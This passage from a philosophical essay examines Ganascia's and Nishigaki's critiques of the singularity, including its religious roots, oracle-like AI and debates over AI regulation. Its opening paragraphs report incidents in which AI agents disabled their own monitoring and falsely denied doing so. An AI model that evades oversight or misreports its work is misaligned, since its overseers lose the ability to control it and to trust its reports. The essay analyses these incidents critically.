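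If the agents were overzealous, Ganascia's description of machines holds up well, since people gave them their tasks and they misread the instructions. But his reassurance fails, because people rely on such monitors to keep control, and the agents weakened them without needing a will to rebel. If the models do tend to evade monitoring, his description is also in doubt, since nobody gave them that aim. Even then, the incidents would not prove that the agents have a moral will. An agent with such a will might make a false denial, but so might one whose training rewarded reports of success.

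The incidents do not change Nishigaki's distinction between autonomous and heteronomous systems. OpenAI set the training procedure and has the models' parameters, so in his terms the agents' rules came from outside. Yet two weeks after the incidents, the company could not explain why its agents had behaved as they did, so being able to know this in principle was of little use to the people in charge.

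Responsibility is easier to trace here than in the cases Nishigaki fears. OpenAI ran the agents with enough access to disable their own monitoring, although a headline about the incidents makes the agents sound like the culprits. The company published the incidents and, according to ABC News, is working to make monitoring harder for models to disable. The false denial could cause more difficulty, because if a user believes such a statement and puts an unmonitored program into service, the user and the developer will each have some reason to blame the other, and both will be tempted to blame the agent.

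## The religious roots and business uses of the singularity story

Ganascia and Nishigaki both think the arguments for the singularity are too weak to explain why so many people believe in it, so they look to religion and money for an explanation. They seem to disagree about which religion is responsible, and this affects how much of Western thought their criticism applies to.

### Gnosis or monotheism

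The hope of defeating death makes the comparison with religion plausible, since Christians have long expected the resurrection of the dead. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes Kurzweil's plan to have an AI bring back his dead father. He keeps 50 boxes of his father's letters, music, bills and other papers for a computer to process. Tiny robots would collect DNA from the grave and retrieve memories from the brains of Kurzweil and anyone else who remembers his father, and the AI would combine all of this material.

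Short accounts of Ganascia's book differ on which religious tradition he compares the singularity to. According to Le blog de Benari, he stresses a parallel with the monotheistic religions and their belief in a better world. The blogger then draws their own conclusion, calling AI's "apostles" a modern version of those religions. Other accounts say Ganascia compares the singularity to Gnosis, a family of religious teachings that developed by the second century. Exactly how he relates it to each tradition is unconfirmed.

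Comparing the singularity to Gnosticism has different implications from comparing it to monotheism. Jews and Christians hold that God made the world and that it is good. Many Gnostics taught that a lesser, flawed being had made it, and some identified this being with the God of the Hebrew Bible. They believed that the human spirit was trapped in matter and that only secret knowledge could free it. If the singularity is a new Gnosis, it is a rival of Europe's main religious tradition, and a critic can reject it without questioning that tradition. If it descends from monotheism, the criticism extends to much of what Europeans and Americans believe about reason and progress.

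*Le transhumanisme est-il une gnose ?* (Deprez, 2019) concludes that transhumanism resembles religion but hardly counts as a Gnosis. Deprez notes that critics often call transhumanists Gnostics but seldom explain why. Copying a mind into a computer does sound Gnostic, since it frees the person from the body. Deprez checks the label against the work of Hans Jonas, a philosopher who wrote a classic study of Gnosticism, by examining two transhumanist ideas, the rejection of the body and the singularity.

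Two differences between Gnosticism and the singularity story are good reasons to agree. Gnostics wanted to leave the material world, whereas Kurzweil wants to rebuild it with better materials, and even his plan to bring back his father begins with bones and teeth. Gnostics also expected knowledge to save the individual who gained it, while the singularity is supposed to arrive for everyone at about the same time.

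Deprez suggests instead that transhumanism may be a new form of Joachimism. Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century Italian abbot, divided history into the ages of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit, and thought the third was close. Some of his followers expected it in 1260. This comparison fits Kurzweil better, because he too divides history into stages and gives a date for the next one. The publisher of Ganascia's book also presents the movement as a new millenarianism. Since Joachim was a Christian monk, the comparison places the source of transhumanism inside monotheism, where Nishigaki looks for it.

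### From the creator god to the technology business

In *AI Genron*, Nishigaki asks why people in the West accept transhumanism so easily. The answer, as Yamamoto sets it out, rests on three ideas. The first is that a single god with a plan of salvation created the universe. The second is that the design is written in *logos*, the Greek word for both "word" and "reason", so correct reasoning leads to the truth. The third is that only a chosen few, the clergy, can interpret the design and work towards justice. If computer scientists take the place of the clergy, the result is close to the belief in absolute knowledge that Nishigaki finds in AI research.

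He then traces these ideas through history. Paul's teaching that believers will be saved carried the faith beyond the Jews, and Roman rulers recognised Christianity because it helped to keep order. In 325 the Council of Nicaea adopted the doctrine of the Trinity, which holds that Father, Son and Holy Spirit are one God. Nishigaki thinks this suited those in power, because if the words of Jesus are the words of God, whoever preaches them acquires absolute authority. He also thinks the doctrine brought humans and God very close together, and that this explains why AI researchers cannot decide whether they are imitating a human mind or building a divine one.

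Later, people who had lived in fear of divine punishment came to see themselves as rational individuals who could improve society through science. The last step is Calvinist predestination, the doctrine that God has already decided whom to save. Nishigaki says it led people to treat success as proof of salvation. Although Jesus helped the poor, salvation now goes to the rich, whose businesses also carry the authority of logic and science. The majority, left in poverty, turn to the singularity as a "new mystical story".

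This account covers two thousand years quickly, and some of the links are weak. The doctrine of the Trinity did not obviously suit rulers, since the emperors Constantius II and Valens supported its opponents. It also reserves divinity for Jesus and gives none to preachers. The step from predestination to business resembles the sociologist Max Weber's account of early capitalism, in which anxious Calvinists looked for signs that God had chosen them. Historians still dispute Weber's account, and applying it to Silicon Valley would require evidence that today's founders think this way, which Yamamoto does not report.

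Nishigaki also draws attention to the influence of Jews in computer science, remarking that a great many outstanding computer scientists, including Kurzweil and the founders of Google, are of Jewish descent. This is no evidence for his thesis. People do not inherit doctrines with their ancestry, and Kurzweil's parents brought him up as a Unitarian. A list of successful Jewish scientists also leaves out counterexamples, such as Joseph Weizenbaum, a Jewish refugee from Nazi Germany who became one of the best-known critics of AI, and believers with no Jewish background, such as Takuya Matsuda. Nishigaki's own history does not need the remark or fit it, since that history depends on the Trinity and predestination, both Christian doctrines. The remark also repeats an old antisemitic pattern, whatever he intended, because it appears beside a passage about a money-worshipping elite.

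### The view from Japan

A critic who writes in Japan may notice assumptions that European readers take for granted. Many scientists find it obvious that there is one truth, the same for every observer, and Nishigaki is right that this idea has a history. But distance from Europe can also make Judaism, Roman Christianity and Calvinism look like a single tradition with a single purpose. Ganascia is closer to the material, and if he does treat the singularity as a Gnosis, he can separate a legitimate science of AI from a doctrine that has become attached to it. But he may then be too lenient towards the science, whose own aims are also grand.

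The contrast between the two men has limits. Nishigaki bases his case on the work of the Chileans Maturana and Varela and the French philosopher Meillassoux, and Europeans also trace ideas about AI to Western religions. Coeckelbergh (2026) does so in *Artificial Religion*, but also traces them to existential hopes that people everywhere share.

That addition helps explain the singularity's appeal in Japan, which Nishigaki's account does not. Few Japanese are Christians, yet the idea influenced SoftBank's plans and filled a hall in Tokyo in 2015. Nishigaki could answer that Japan imported the idea along with the technology, but people who took it up without the religious background must have had other reasons. Matsuda's main reason was fear of national decline, which doesn't depend on belief in a creator god. Monotheism may have shaped how Americans describe the singularity without being necessary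 for belief in it.

### Whether origins matter

Even if Nishigaki is right about every link, it does not follow that the singularity is false. When the Belgian priest Georges Lemaître proposed that the universe had expanded from a "primeval atom", some physicists distrusted the idea because it sounded like Genesis. Lemaître's religion stopped mattering to the argument after astronomers found radiation left over from the hot early universe.

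The singularity also has defenders with no religious premises. In *Singularité technologique, Singularité théologique*, Kammerer (2013) takes the position of an atheist who believes that nothing exists outside the material universe, and argues that such a person should take seriously the possibility that a godlike being will come into existence. To answer him, a critic has to show what is wrong with the argument, not just that it resembles theology.

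The origins of a belief do matter when someone offers the number of believers as evidence. By Bayes' rule, learning that many intelligent people believe in the singularity multiplies the odds that it is coming by the probability of such widespread belief if it is coming, divided by the probability of such belief if it is not. If fear of death would produce the same number of believers either way, this ratio is 1, and a reader who gave the singularity one chance in ten before hearing about its believers should still give it one chance in ten.

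Explaining belief in the singularity by its religious roots can cancel the support that famous believers seem to provide, but it cannot make the singularity less likely than it seemed without their endorsement. To show that it is less likely, a critic needs arguments about machines, such as doubts about whether computing power will keep growing.

### The oracle and the amplifier

Nishigaki warns, independently of his history of religion, that an AI system is still a machine and that its operators can manipulate it in secret. If they present it as a being with a mind of its own and persuade the public to treat its output as a divine oracle, they will have created what he calls a clever form of religious domination for the twenty-first century. He recalls that a religion founded to rescue the oppressed later served to justify the exploitation of people of colour and the destruction of cultures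 around the world. He fears that stories about superhuman AI could serve the rich in the same way.

Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, makes a similar argument in the United States. According to Publishers Weekly's *A Humanist's View on Faith in Technology*, he compares the spread of faith in technology to the conversions that followed the emperor Constantine's adoption of a Christian symbol in 312. The magazine suggests that this faith may be today's tool for ruling the world.

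Yamamoto adds that people may mistake a program for an oracle even when nobody encourages them to. Some chatbot users have come to believe that the programs have supernatural powers, or use them to tell fortunes. More ordinary cases are probably more important. Yamamoto mentions credit scores and predictions of whether an offender will commit another crime, where the program may have learned old prejudices from its data. A loan applicant who distrusts a bank clerk has much less to argue with when the clerk can only read out a number.

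Nishigaki proposes aiming for IA, an intelligence amplifier, instead of AI. The psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had already written about amplifying intelligence in 1956, and the engineer Douglas Engelbart set out a programme for "augmenting human intellect" in 1962. Nishigaki bases the idea on his own theory, in which only living beings have purposes. He therefore wants computers to strengthen people's power to live while leaving the purposes to people.

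In a hospital, a program used as an oracle would report that a patient has cancer. An amplifier would mark the suspicious area on the scan, show similar cases and leave the diagnosis to the doctor. The same network could do either, depending on how the hospital uses it. A doctor with two minutes for each patient may approve whatever the program marks, so hospitals that want an amplifier have to give their doctors the time and authority to disagree.

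The proposal also leaves out whose intelligence the machine amplifies. A company that can afford a thousand times more computing than its customers will gain far more from it than they do. Nishigaki's amplifier addresses his fear of machines that replace human judgement, but he would also need rules about ownership and access to address his fear of the rich.

### Firefighters who start fires

Ganascia worries most about companies that operate across borders and answer to no electorate. In his interview with La Réserve Magazine, he discusses Elon Musk, who expects computers to overtake people and seize power, and wants to strengthen human brains with implants so that people can compete. Ganascia replies that whoever controlled the implant could put anything into its owner's brain, or erase everything. Musk is therefore both warning of the danger and developing a remedy that would give its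 supplier more power than any machine has had so far.

Ganascia still held this concern after ChatGPT appeared. Visionary Marketing (2024) reports his advice to keep control of the machine and to be wary of the people behind AI rather than of AI itself.

Leroux and Larivée credit Ganascia's book with comparing those who raise the alarm about the singularity to a *pompier pyromane*, a firefighter who starts fires. They also list the motives he suggests: human hubris, publicity for the companies and political gain. His exact wording is unconfirmed.

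Prévost (2024), in *Les prophètes de l'IA*, argues that AI start-ups now pitch investors an imminent end of times, in which an AI is so intelligent that it could either save people or destroy them. Advertising a product as a threat to humanity can attract investors because a technology that could end the world must be extremely powerful, and they will pay for that power.

Leroux and Larivée add that companies lose little by warning of disaster, because if it does not come, people will only be relieved. They compare this to the year 2000 bug, but that example weakens their argument. The fault was real, and so little went wrong partly because programmers had spent years repairing it. The absence of a disaster does not by itself show whether the warning was false or people acted on it in time.

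The firefighter image has a similar limit, since a firefighter who started the fire can still be right that the house is burning. Science News' *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous* reviews a book in which Adam Becker calls that vision implausible and morally fraught. Wood (2025) replies in *The most dangerous book about AI ever written* that such debunking makes readers complacent about the risks of future AI systems. Becker's criticism of the billionaires' dreams of space and immortality is compatible with Wood's concern about the risks, because AI could be dangerous even if none of those dreams came true.

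In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The case for an international effort is that a company or country that slows down alone may lose ground to the others.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, with support from Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In November he proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading laboratories and let the government block risky training. A laboratory would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, so that people have time to examine it first. Amodei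 opposes a general pause.

As Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Such rules can favour large companies because compliance takes up a smaller share of their revenue. Suppose the required tests cost 50 million dollars a year. A company with revenue of 10 billion would spend 0.5 per cent of it on them, while a challenger with revenue of 100 million would spend 50 per cent. Established laboratories also know most about the technology, so officials may depend on them when deciding what counts as safe.

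Ganascia's suspicion of companies' motives fits this charge well, but parts of the plan fit it poorly. The waiting period would fall first on whichever laboratory had the strongest model, and could give its rivals up to three months to catch up. A government with the power to block training could also use it against Anthropic. A company that wanted only publicity could have issued another warning about the end of the world. Proposing rules that would restrict itself is better evidence of sincere concern, though not conclusive, because Amodei may expect the rules to hurt competitors more. The employees' motives are also mixed, since many people at AI companies own shares in them. Sacks came to politics from technology investment, and comparing the backgrounds of the people involved cannot settle the matter.

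The danger needs separate evidence, such as OpenAI's report that its own agents had weakened their monitoring. If that danger justifies regulation, the charge of regulatory capture becomes a reason to write the rules carefully. If the companies chose and paid their evaluators, they would stay in control, much like the clergy in Nishigaki's history, who alone could interpret the design. If a public body appointed the evaluators and published their findings, the companies would have to answer to a democratic state, which Ganascia says they now avoid doing.
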